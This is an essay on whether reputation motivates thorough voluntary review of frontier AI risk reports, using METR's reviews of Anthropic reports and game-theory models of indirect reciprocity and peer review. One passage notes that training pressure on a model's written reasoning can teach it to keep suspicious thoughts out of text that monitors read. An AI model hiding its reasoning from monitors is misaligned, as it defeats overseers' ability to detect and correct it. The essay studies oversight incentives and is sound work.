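# Does reputation sustain thorough voluntary review of frontier AI safety evaluations?

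## What outside reviewers of AI safety evaluations do, and why reputation might reward them

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, develop the most capable general AI models. They publish evidence and arguments that their models are safe enough to build and use. Outsiders sometimes examine that evidence and publish an opinion of it, though most have no duty to do so. The main reward they can expect is a good reputation, and it is an open question whether that prospect makes them review the evidence thoroughly.

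Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, runs to more than a hundred pages and rates the danger from the company's models in several categories. Anthropic rated the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would automate scientific research and development (R&D) "very low", based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems and the danger that their developers lose control of them, reviewed the section on this risk and published its verdict in May. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It reached the same conclusion because of its own test results, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research in the months since its release.

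### Reviewing, testing and auditing

A safety evaluation is a test, or an argument based on tests, meant to show how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. A risk report combines many such evaluations into a company's published case that the risk from its models is at a stated level. It covers more than a system card, the document Anthropic issues with each new model. In its risk reports, Anthropic also assesses its security controls and other safeguards, includes models that only its staff can use, and gives an overall level of risk for each category. An outside review is a written judgment of a safety evaluation or risk report by people the company does not employ.

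Reviewers here assess somebody else's evidence, whereas testers produce their own. METR does both jobs, and its running list of publications, *Updates*, has separate entries for them. METR published a summary of its own pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report in October. METR is responsible for the results of its tests, but in the review it had to judge whether Anthropic's results supported Anthropic's interpretation of them. The two jobs overlap in practice, since reviewers draw on their own tests where they have them, as METR did with Opus 4.6.

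Auditing is more ambitious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. So an auditor needs a standard to check against and enough access to catch a false statement, and both are scarce. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

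In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much to audit yet. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or refute cleanly, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk. If she is right, an outside review of a risk report is more like a referee's report on a scientific paper than an accountant's certificate. The referee gives an expert opinion on whether the data support the conclusion, but has no rulebook to settle disagreements.

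### What a thorough review takes

A thorough review includes checking data, methods and inferences, which takes more work than reading and commenting. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers graded each major claim on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. A reviewer could assign those grades quickly from the document alone, but getting them right requires asking for the material the company relied on and checking whether it is sound.

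Reviewing even a short text takes time. The section on automated R&D in the February report fills about five pages, and METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered the final versions on 27 April. Later reports are longer. Anthropic's August 2026 report has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims in the case on misalignment alone, meaning the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two of those claims divide into four further claims each. A reviewer would have to assess every claim, and then whether together they support the overall rating.

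Outside reviewers can find problems that a reader of the published text would miss. Anthropic had written that no participant in its staff survey believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for concern, but METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. A more consequential case arose during the two months of work on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic first told the reviewers that it had put negligible training pressure on its model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

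Very little of this effort is visible from outside. A reviewer who recalculates a figure and finds it correct may write the same sentence as one who took the figure on trust. Successful criticism can disappear because the company corrects its report before anyone else reads it. METR disclosed in a footnote that an earlier draft of its 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them in the meantime. Without the footnote, readers would not know that the draft had listed more issues.

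Confidentiality also hides some of the evidence behind a review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. The verdict is also weak evidence of how careful a review was. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in all five reviews of the company's risk reports that it published between October 2025 and November 2026, the latest being METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who approved all five reports without reading them would have reached the same verdicts. Events are unlikely to reveal the difference soon, because a year will usually pass without a catastrophe even after a poor review.

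Cotra sees the same problem and proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods. She argues that when evaluators examine a company and report only their judgment, hardly anyone can tell whether they investigated well. Publishing the evidence and methods would let other scientists judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. She concedes that this is only a partial remedy. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it described its methods in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code.

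### Who gains and who pays

A reliable check on a risk report is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. Rival companies also benefit because, as Cotra notes, they learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public information. The reviewer does weeks of work but benefits no more from the review than people who read it without contributing.

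This invites free-riding, which means enjoying a public good without doing a share of the work. An organisation can free-ride by reviewing nothing and waiting for others to do it. Less obviously, it can publish an opinion and take credit for scrutiny without doing the checking. This is harder to detect, because far fewer people can tell that a review is shallow than can see that none was published. So many reviews may be published while little checking is done, even if everyone involved agrees that careful reviews are worth much more than the effort they take.

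Reputation could reward reviewers personally for work that benefits the public. A reviewer known for care might attract donations, invitations from companies, job offers and readers. For this to work, careful reviewers must gain enough more than careless ones to make up for the extra weeks of work, so the people who give the rewards must at least sometimes find out who was careful. Respecting everyone who publishes a review would increase the number of reviews without improving their quality.

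Arguably, companies themselves will want strict reviewers, though this again assumes that outsiders can tell strict reviewers from lenient ones. An endorsement is worth having only if the public believes it, and the public has more reason to believe a reviewer with a record of finding fault. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise and independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. If outsiders cannot tell the difference, a lenient reviewer's endorsement is just as useful to the company and much less trouble to get.

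### Three senses of "voluntary"

Outside review is voluntary for a company wherever no law requires it to admit a reviewer. Anthropic says it chose outside review because it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions whose full basis it cannot publish, since some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. But companies do not use every opportunity for review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

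Reviewers can also decline, or review only part of a report. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worked through the 186-page August report without being invited, but he could see only the public version.

The reviewer's effort is also voluntary. Once a company and a reviewer have agreed to a review, nobody makes the reviewer ask a second question after a reassuring first answer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that their review was "relatively lightweight" and rested solely on the company's internal report, but this disclosure was also voluntary. Effort is the hardest part for reputation to sustain, because a question left unasked is not public in the way a refusal to take part is.

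Salaried staff at donation-funded nonprofits do much of this voluntary reviewing. METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its October review lists three contributors, while its November reviews carry only the organisation's name. A good reputation may therefore bring the organisation money and access but do little for the person who spent a week on one survey question, unless managers notice and reward that kind of work. The organisation also has to please both donors, who may fund tough reviews, and companies, which decide who gets access and may prefer a reviewer who is easier to work with.

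### Two hypotheses

If reputation sustains thorough review, careful reviewers should gain more funding, access or standing than careless ones, and these gains should depend more on the quality of their checking than on the attention it attracts. Reviewers should also stay thorough where few people look, such as in appendices, in later reviews in a series, at companies that rarely make the news, and in replications that confirm what people already believed.

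The rival hypothesis is that reputation rewards only work that is easily seen and cited. Reviewers would then put their effort into headline findings, famous companies and papers they can publish, and the quality of their other work would depend on conscience or a contract. Good reviews of famous companies' risk reports would be expected under either hypothesis, so they do little to decide between the two, and reviews of more obscure work are better evidence.

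Even those cases need careful interpretation, since people are also thorough for reasons unrelated to reputation. Someone who joined a nonprofit out of fear of a catastrophe may check an appendix that no one else will read. Persistent effort that no one sees therefore supports the first hypothesis only if there is also evidence that reviewers benefit from being careful. Each hypothesis can also be true in different settings. For example, a small circle of experts who see one another's working papers may reward care that the wider public would never notice.

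No study has directly tested whether reputation makes reviewers of AI safety evaluations more thorough. The closest evidence comes from five sources. Mathematical models and simulations show when the benefits of a good reputation can make up for the sacrifice needed to earn it. They include models of image scoring, a rule that raises a person's score each time they help and lowers it each time they refuse. In laboratory games, researchers can make the same act visible or hidden and watch what people do, though the stakes are small. Journals and AI conferences have run field trials on real reviewers with real manuscripts. Data on citations and similar measures indicate which work gets credit. The fifth source is the record of actual reviews from 2025 and 2026. It is the closest to the question, but it is short, and one reviewer, METR, and one company, Anthropic, figure so heavily in it that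 the effect of reputation is hard to separate from the character of those two organisations.

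## Models of indirect reciprocity: when a good name repays the cost of helping

If a good reputation rewards a careful reviewer, the reward seldom comes from the people the review protects. Evolutionary theorists call this indirect reciprocity, meaning cooperation that benefits the helper because third parties who learn of it later help them. The theory was developed to explain why people help others they are unlikely to meet again. Its standard models don't include reviewers or AI companies, but they are useful here because they show how often other people must notice help for it to be worth giving.

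### The donation game and image scoring

The basic model is the donation game, in which one player, the donor, can give another, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to the donor, where b is larger than c. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the payoffs when both players can help. Two helpers gain b − c each, and two refusers gain nothing. A refuser who meets a helper gains b, while the helper loses c. Refusing is better by c whatever the other player does, so helping can survive only if it brings some further reward.

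*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a reward for helping that comes through a score everyone can see. All players start at zero. A donor gains one point by helping and loses one by refusing, whatever the reason for the refusal, and the recipient's score stays the same. Each player has a fixed strategy, a whole number k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everyone and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

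Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 such players. Each generation had 125 encounters between random pairs, so players had 2.5 encounters on average and almost never met the same partner twice. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. At the end of a generation, players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited the strategy but not the score. Among people, imitation would replace inheritance, with more players copying the strategies that earn most. The population started with a random mixture of strategies, and after 166 generations every player used k = 0.

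Cooperation was less secure when offspring occasionally switched to a random strategy, because the population then went through endless cycles. Without defectors, who never help, players who help everyone do as well as those who discriminate, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once these indiscriminate helpers are common, defectors can exploit them and spread, until strict discriminators drive the defectors out again. In reviewing, the indiscriminate helpers would be funders and readers who reward every reviewer alike. This does no harm while all reviewers are careful, but it lets reviewers benefit from being careless.

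Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies in which donors considered only their own score, not the recipient's. Donors then helped in fewer than 0.1% of encounters, because a good score benefits a player only if others use it to decide whom to help.

In another variant, players could stop helping once their own score was high enough. The most common strategy was to stop at a score of 1 when everyone knew every score, but at 4 when only some players saw each act, since many good deeds then earned no credit. This suggests that a reviewer with an established reputation may be tempted to rely on it and put less effort into new reviews, particularly if admirers are less familiar with the reviewer's recent work.

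### How often others must notice

Nowak and Sigmund next limited the view of each encounter to about ten randomly chosen onlookers. Everyone else's opinion of the donor stayed the same. Cooperative strategies made up, on average, 90% of the total in populations of 20, 47% in populations of 50 and 18% in populations of 100. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100, so a donor in the larger group is much less likely to know what the recipient did before.

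They derived an exact condition from a simpler version of the model. A player has a good image if their latest decision was to help and a bad image if it was to refuse. Defectors never help, and discriminators help unless they know that the recipient has a bad image. A donor knows the recipient's image with probability q.

Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator and one player is deciding whether to help. Helping costs c. Refusing saves c but leaves the player with a bad image. The next time this player needs help, the donor knows of the refusal with probability q, and then the player loses the benefit b. With probability 1 − q the donor does not know, gives the player the benefit of the doubt and helps anyway. The expected loss from refusing is therefore q times b. Helping is the better choice when this loss is larger than the cost of helping:

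qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b.

The ratio c/b is the cost of helping as a fraction of the later reward. If that ratio is one half, others must know about the helper's good image more than half of the time for helping to be worthwhile.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. All players begin with a good image, so defectors receive help until someone learns of their first refusal. The game must last long enough for discriminators to make up for this early disadvantage. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 1, this threshold is only about 1.2 rounds, but it grows without limit as q falls towards c/b.

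The equations also imply that, in a long game, discriminators must make up more than c/(bq) of the population. If only half of those who hand out rewards consider reputation, q has to be twice as high as if all of them did.

In the game, b is both what a recipient gains and what a helper can later expect to receive, because everyone plays both roles. For a reviewer, the two are separate. A review might save the public from a disaster, but only the help the reviewer receives in return counts towards b.

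### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A superficial review takes 5 units of effort and brings the reviewer 20 units of later help, such as grants, invitations or job offers, if the people who can offer that help notice the review. Publishing one is worthwhile for the reviewer if the probability that they notice is above 5/20, or 0.25. Making the review thorough takes a further 35 units of effort and brings a further 80 units of help if those people can tell that it was thorough. The extra effort is worthwhile if the probability that they can tell is above 35/80, or about 0.44.

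Now suppose that they notice the review 90% of the time but recognise its thoroughness only 10% of the time.

| Choice | Cost | Expected later help | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Superficial review | 5 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | +13 |
| Thorough review | 40 | 18 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 | −14 |

Here, reputation supports reviewing but not thorough reviewing, and a careful reviewer ends up worse off than someone who published nothing. Greater respect for thorough reviewers could fix this, but with a 10% chance of detection, it would have to be worth more than 350 units to cover the extra 35 units of work.

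A detection rate just above the threshold may not be enough. If observers recognise thoroughness half the time, the formula for the number of rounds gives (40 + 35)/(40 − 35), or 15. In a field that produces only a few reviews a year, reputation might take a long time to favour careful reviewers. If only half the funders care about thoroughness, those who do must recognise it almost 88% of the time.

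### Honest and hypocritical helpers

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, built a model in which onlookers always see what a donor does in public but learn of a private act only with probability q. Honest players help deserving recipients in both situations, while hypocrites help them only in public. A reviewer who works carefully on a famous company's headline claims and skims the appendices would be a hypocrite in this sense.

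Honesty is stable when b/c is greater than q̄/q, where q is the probability that someone observes a private act and q̄ is the average probability across public and private acts. A hypocrite saves c by not helping in private, but gets a bad name with probability q and then loses b in every round until someone sees them do a good deed. That takes 1/q̄ rounds on average, so the expected loss is qb/q̄.

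This condition is less demanding than q > c/b, because a bad name lasts until someone sees the player behave well. If half of all acts are public, then with the worked example's cost of 35 and reward of 80, q only has to exceed 0.28, rather than 0.44, for honesty to be stable. If 90% of acts are public, the threshold rises to 0.41, because a player with a bad name soon gets a chance to repair it publicly. A reviewer caught being careless could likewise recover by publishing a few prominent reviews.

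A detection rate of 10% is too low in either case, but hypocrisy is stable in both. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested 256 social norms, or rules for judging what a donor did, and found 48 that could sustain hypocrisy and 9 that could sustain honesty. Never helping anyone was stable under all 256. The model fits reviewing imperfectly because it treats the visible and the hidden as separate occasions, whereas the visible and hidden parts of a review often belong to the same document.

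### When a refusal is justified

The main objection to image scoring is that it penalises people for upholding it (Leimar and Hammerstein, 2001). Someone who refuses to help a known defector loses a point, just as a defector would. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes how players may decline to punish defectors to protect their own scores. If they do, defectors lose nothing and the reason for helping disappears.

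*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) summarises later theoretical work which found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to give help they meant to give. One accidental refusal gives a well-meaning player a bad image. Others then refuse to help that player and get bad images themselves.

The usual reply is standing, a rule the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Under this rule, a player loses a good name by refusing to help someone in good repute, but not by refusing someone in bad repute. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Panchanathan and Boyd showed that standing keeps cooperation stable despite errors that ruin image scoring. However, observers have to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

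*Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2015) explains how Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for other rules that work. If reputations are either good or bad, and observers take into account the donor's action, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation, there are 256 ways to judge donors. Combined with 16 rules for deciding when to help, these make 4,096 possible strategies. Only eight of the 256 ways of judging, known as the "leading eight", can sustain cooperation when everyone adopts them.

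Under all eight norms, helping a good player earns a good name and refusing a good player earns a bad one. A good player who refuses a bad player keeps a good name. The norms differ in how they judge three cases: a good player who helps a bad one, a bad player who helps a bad one, and a bad player who refuses a bad one. Each case has two possible verdicts, which gives eight combinations. Sigmund notes that Ohtsuki and Iwasa proved that a group already judging by one of these norms can resist players who behave differently, but not that it can resist people who judge by a different norm.

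The standing rule would protect the reputation of an outside reviewer who refuses to endorse a poor risk report, if everyone agrees the report is poor. If funders think the company is reckless while other companies think it is responsible, the refusal looks justified to the funders and unfair to the other companies.

### When observers disagree

Hilbe and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement in a model where each player keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. The donor and recipient always observe the donor's choice, other players observe it with probability q, and any of them may mistake help for refusal or the reverse. A single mistake can spread. Suppose Alice wrongly believes Bob is bad and refuses to help him. Observers who think Bob is good consider the refusal unjustified and label Alice bad. If Carol missed this and later helps Alice, players who think Alice is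 bad may judge Carol differently from those who do not.

In simulations, followers of each of the leading eight norms competed with players who always help and players who never do. Each simulation had 50 players, a benefit (b) five times the cost (c), a 90% chance (q) of observing an act and a 5% chance of misreading it. These values easily satisfy q > c/b, since c/b is only 0.2. Yet four of the eight norms each averaged less than 1% of the population. Two others held 30% and 24%. Followers of another norm made up half of the population, but they came to think badly of everyone and never helped.

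Only "consistent standing" did well, with 89%. Under this norm there is always exactly one choice, helping or refusing, that gives the donor a good name. But cooperation rarely rose above 65% in the simulations where this norm was common. Even when everyone followed it and saw every act, cooperation fell below 70% once observers misread more than 5% of acts.

The norms failed for different reasons. The four that almost vanished give a good name to a bad player who refuses to help another bad player, so defectors could improve their reputations by refusing one another. Followers of these norms judged between 31% and 50% of defectors to be good. Under "stern judging", which condemns any help to a bad player, opinions became unrelated to behaviour. Sigmund reports simulations by Satoshi Uchida in which a population of stern judges ended up doing no better than if its members had tossed coins.

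Sigmund calculated approximately what share of opinions remain good when everyone in a group follows the same norm and 1% of intended help fails. The share is about 91% under a milder form of standing, 50% under stern judging, and zero under image scoring. But the milder form of standing is one of the four norms that almost vanished in competition with defectors, despite agreement among its followers.

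One of several proposals to limit the damage is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores, so that a single bad report lowers a reputation only slightly. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that such scores can keep cooperation stable. This favours judging reviewers on a long record rather than on their latest review.

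*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) gives a further reason not to treat q > c/b as universal. In that model, both reputation and help vary by degrees. When people saw only some acts, this mainly changed how the group approached a steady state and had little effect on whether cooperation was stable. But cooperation needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost if reputations hardly responded to what people did. A funder who never revises their opinion of a famous reviewer would create that difficulty, however many reviews they read.

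Another reply is to have one institution assign reputations on everyone's behalf. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) points out that Ohtsuki and Iwasa's original result already depends on a similar arrangement, in which a central authority updates each donor's reputation and the whole population adopts its verdict. Mistakes are then less harmful, because everyone makes the same ones and nobody takes a justified refusal for an unjustified one. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out which norms are stable when assessment is public but subject to errors, and the leading eight are among them.

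A body that graded outside reviews could fill this role for AI safety. It would prevent opinions from diverging, but the system would then depend on that body's ability to recognise a thorough review. Hilbe and colleagues suggest a less formal alternative, in which people share and discuss what they know. Norms that fail when people judge alone may then succeed. Such discussion would be easier in a small circle of specialists than among the general public.

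### Who pays to judge the judges

Most of these models assume that finding out who deserves help takes no effort. In practice, telling a thorough review from a superficial one may require repeating part of the work. Everyone who relies on a reviewer's reputation benefits when somebody checks whether it is deserved, but each would prefer that somebody else did the checking. This is second-order free-riding, which means leaving to others the burden of judging, rewarding or punishing people based on whether they contribute.

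Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, modelled the problem with four types of player. Some always help and some never do. "Paying discriminators" help only those in good repute and pay a share of the cost of assessing reputations. "Evading discriminators" use the same information to make the same choices but contribute nothing. Both kinds of discriminator are therefore equally likely to receive help, so evaders do better than payers, however small the assessment fee, until nobody pays it. The discriminators then have no information to act on, and cooperation collapses.

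Sasaki and colleagues propose collecting the fee first, by letting players pay into a central account before each round of the donation game. Discriminators then help only recipients who have a good record and have paid the fee, so evaders lose all later help. When mistakes are rare, paying discriminators can persist if the benefit of an act of help minus its cost, b − c, is larger than the fee. In their example, the benefit is 1.5, the cost 1 and the fee 0.3, and about 61.5% of possible starting mixtures of strategies end with a population of paying discriminators.

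They also acknowledge an unresolved problem, which is that some players might pay the fee but still help those who have not paid. Such players can spread by chance in a population of payers, which weakens the threat to evaders.

For outside review, the remedy might be a common fund, supported by donors and AI companies, that pays experts to recheck a sample of reviews. It is easy to establish whether an organisation has paid, but much harder to establish whether the experts rechecked anything properly, and readers face the same problem with the original review. Prepayment can stop people from avoiding paying for assessment, but it cannot by itself ensure that the assessors are careful.

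Panchanathan and Boyd applied indirect reciprocity to public goods in their 2004 paper *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*. As Sasaki and colleagues summarise it, players can first contribute to a collective project and then help one another individually. Some follow a shunning strategy and withhold help from anyone who did not contribute. The threat of losing later help can sustain contributions.

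Shunning has an advantage over punishments such as fining or attacking a free-rider, which use up the punisher's own resources and so tempt people to leave the punishing to others. Withholding help saves the punisher c, and under a rule like standing it does not damage the punisher's reputation. A funder who declines to renew a careless reviewer's grant likewise keeps the money, but still has to find out who was careless. Sasaki and colleagues added the expense of finding out to the theory.

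### One reviewer, several audiences

Panchanathan and Boyd's arrangement is probably the closest match to outside review. A thorough review corresponds to the contribution to a public good, and the later help corresponds to grants, jobs, invitations and access to unreleased models. An important difference is that the players in these models are all of one kind, and any of them may later be able to help any other. A reviewer depends on funders, fellow researchers and AI companies, who control different rewards, see different parts of the work and want different things from it.

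A harsh review helps the public by exposing a weakness in the evidence, but the company may see it as a refusal to help because the reviewer withheld an endorsement it wanted. Under image scoring, the reviewer's score would rise with the public and fall with the company. The standing rule does not resolve this conflict, since the two may disagree about whether the company deserved the endorsement.

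We can add this conflict to the worked example, again with invented numbers. Suppose funders and fellow researchers recognise thoroughness 60% of the time. The extra reward of 80 is then worth 48 on average, which more than covers the extra cost of 35. But thorough reviews also tend to embarrass the company, which notices this 90% of the time and responds by withdrawing access worth 20 to the reviewer. The expected loss is 18, which leaves the thorough reviewer 5 units worse off than the superficial one. The reviewer therefore has a reason to be less thorough, even though funders and fellow researchers recognise good work often enough to satisfy q > c/b.

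The company is also likely to be the best-informed audience. It knows which documents the reviewer requested and what follow-up questions they asked, whereas funders usually see only the published text. In 2025, when METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its claim about training pressure, Anthropic could see how carefully the reviewers were working. A company that wants to find its own errors before publication might value such a reviewer, and its high q would support thoroughness, but one that mainly wants a quick endorsement would use the same knowledge to choose somebody else next time.

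Online trading shows why it matters whose opinion determines a reputation. Sigmund attributes the high level of honesty on eBay to a very simple system in which customers rate their satisfaction with their trading partners. The system works without any sophisticated norm, arguably because the seller is supposed to serve the customer who gives the rating. An outside reviewer, however, is supposed to serve the public, so the same system would reward leniency if the reviewed company's satisfaction determined the reviewer's reputation.

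The same parties also meet more often in outside review than in the standard model. Nowak and Sigmund made repeated meetings between the same two players so rare that direct reciprocation could not explain cooperation. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in little more than a year, so each side can reward or punish the other directly. The small size of the field should still make reputation more effective, as it did in the simulated groups of 20, if its members see enough of one another's work.

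A review is also meant to change the reviewed company's reputation, but in the standard model only the donor's reputation changes. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) extended the leading eight to norms under which the recipient's reputation can change too. In reviewing, people need to trust the reviewer before they think worse of the company, but those who already trust the company may take the criticism as evidence against the reviewer.

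Simulations designed around peer review, such as Righi and Takács's, drop some of these simplifications, and experiments with human players test whether people respond to visibility as the theory predicts. Neither gives a value of q for real reviews. That value depends on whether readers can recognise a good review, which journals and AI conferences have tested in field trials.

A reviewer also has some control over q. In the models, onlookers see or miss an act by chance, but a reviewer can make thoroughness easier to recognise by publishing evidence and methods, as Cotra proposes. This raises the cost c, and it may be impossible where the company has a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from a review before publication.

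## Simulated peer review: good papers and careless reviews

Scientific journals, much like the readers of AI companies' risk reports, rely on reviewers who are usually unpaid and whose care is hard to observe. In *The miracle of peer review and development in science*, Righi and Takács (2017) simulated a community of scientists to see whether reputation could keep such reviewers careful. Unlike the players in the donation game, these scientists both write and review papers, and they can do one well and the other badly. Reputation sometimes led them to write good papers but hardly ever to review carefully.

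### One journal and 1,200 scientists

In each period, each of the 1,200 scientists writes one paper and submits it to the same journal. The editor sends every paper to two scientists picked at random, who recommend accepting or rejecting it. Each scientist reviews two papers per period on average and never more than four. The journal has room for 30% of the submissions.

Writing a good paper takes 1 unit of effort, and writing a bad one takes none. Publication is worth 3 units to the author in both cases. A careful review always identifies the paper's quality correctly and takes the reviewer E units of effort, where Righi and Takács specify only that E is more than 0 and less than 1. A careless review takes no effort and is no more accurate than a coin toss.

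Each scientist follows one strategy for writing papers and reviewing them. If reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, there are four strategies, since papers and reviews can each be careful or careless. If they do know, they can also review carefully more often the better the author's public reputation is, which makes six strategies. All strategies start out equally common. Each scientist has a 1% chance per period of reconsidering their strategy, and strategies that earn more than average become more common.

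### Two kinds of reputation

The editor keeps a score for each scientist:

editor's score = GP − R − 2 × BP + 0.1 × (GR − BR)

Here GP and BP are the numbers of good and bad papers the scientist has published, and R is the number of papers the journal has rejected. GR and BR are the numbers of accurate and inaccurate reviews. The editor learns the true quality of every published paper and marks a review as accurate if its recommendation matched that quality. Nobody learns the true quality of a rejected paper, so the editor marks a review of one as accurate if the reviewer recommended rejection.

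Other scientists see only a simpler score:

public score = GP − BP

Reviews do not affect the public score, and a bad paper lowers it only as much as a good one raises it. A scientist with ten good and four bad publications has a public score of 6, while a colleague with five good publications and no bad ones has a score of 5. Leaving rejections and reviews aside, the editor would give the first scientist 2 points and the second 5.

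Even in the editor's score, ten accurate reviews are worth no more than one good paper. A scientist who does the usual two reviews per period can gain or lose at most 0.2 points from them, whereas publishing a good paper instead of a bad one makes a difference of 3 points.

The editor's way of marking reviews also favours reviewers who reject. If the journal publishes a paper only when both reviewers approve, a vote to reject always leads to rejection. The editor then always marks that vote as accurate, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect record. A careful reviewer who approves a good paper gets a bad mark whenever the other reviewer tosses a coin and rejects it. Righi and Takács acknowledge that rejection is the safer recommendation, although none of their simulated scientists follows a strategy of always rejecting.

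### Why careful reviewing dies out

Suppose both reviewers must approve and all reviewers are careless. Each approves half of the papers, so 25% pass, whether they are good or bad. A careless author earns 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 per period on average. A careful author has the same chance of publication but loses 1 to the effort, which leaves −0.25. Careful reviewing also takes effort and brings the reviewer no benefit.

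| Strategy | Average payoff per period if other reviewers are careless |
|---|---|
| Careless papers, careless reviews | 0.75 |
| Careful papers, careless reviews | −0.25 |
| Careless papers, careful reviews | 0.75 − 2E |
| Careful papers, careful reviews | −0.25 − 2E |

In the simulations, the first of these strategies took over the whole population. Reviewing collapsed even though the editor's score partly depended on it, because scientists earn far more reputation from papers than from reviews and the accuracy of a review rarely changes anyone's payoff. When only a quarter of papers pass, the journal has space for all of them, and the editor never needs the scores.

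The collapse therefore occurs because b, the later benefit of a good review, is close to zero in the condition q > c/b. Poor observation is not the cause, since q is high when this editor sees every recommendation and learns the quality of everything in the journal.

Careful authors would benefit if enough reviewers were careful. Let p be the share of reviewers who are. Any one reviewer approves a good paper with probability (1 + p)/2 and a bad one with probability (1 − p)/2. Both reviewers must approve, so the chances of publication are the squares of these numbers, which differ by p. Writing a good paper therefore adds 3p to an author's expected payoff, but the care it takes subtracts 1, so it is worthwhile only if more than a third of reviewers are careful. This calculation ignores the journal's limited space.

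When authors are anonymous, half of the reviewers are careful at the start, so good papers are initially worth writing. But careful reviewers always get a lower payoff than careless ones who write the same kind of paper, so the share of careful reviewers falls. Once it drops below a third, good papers are no longer worth writing either.

### Giving the editor's score more influence

Righi and Takács tried four rules for papers on which the two reviewers disagree. The editor could reject the paper, accept it, follow the reviewer the editor had scored higher, or follow one picked at random, with better odds for the higher-scored reviewer. The last two rules gave reliable reviewers more influence, but careless papers and reviews still took over. A good reviewing record mainly gave scientists more say over other people's papers, which earned them nothing.

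Surprisingly, the most lenient rule worked best. If a paper needs only one approval and reviews are random, about 75% of papers pass, far more than the journal can print. The editor then ranks the authors by their scores and publishes papers from the top of the list, so reputation affects payoffs directly. In some runs this allowed careful authors to survive alongside careless ones, but reviewing hardly improved. Righi and Takács say in one passage that a few scientists both wrote and reviewed carefully, but in their conclusion they report that nobody put effort into reviews.

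Under this lenient rule, careful writing became more common as the journal's space increased. When the journal prints nearly everything, the editor discovers nearly every bad paper, and its author's score falls. When space is limited, random reviewers reject good papers as often as bad ones, and careful authors lose points for undeserved rejections. More space made no noticeable difference when the editor followed the reviewer with the higher score.

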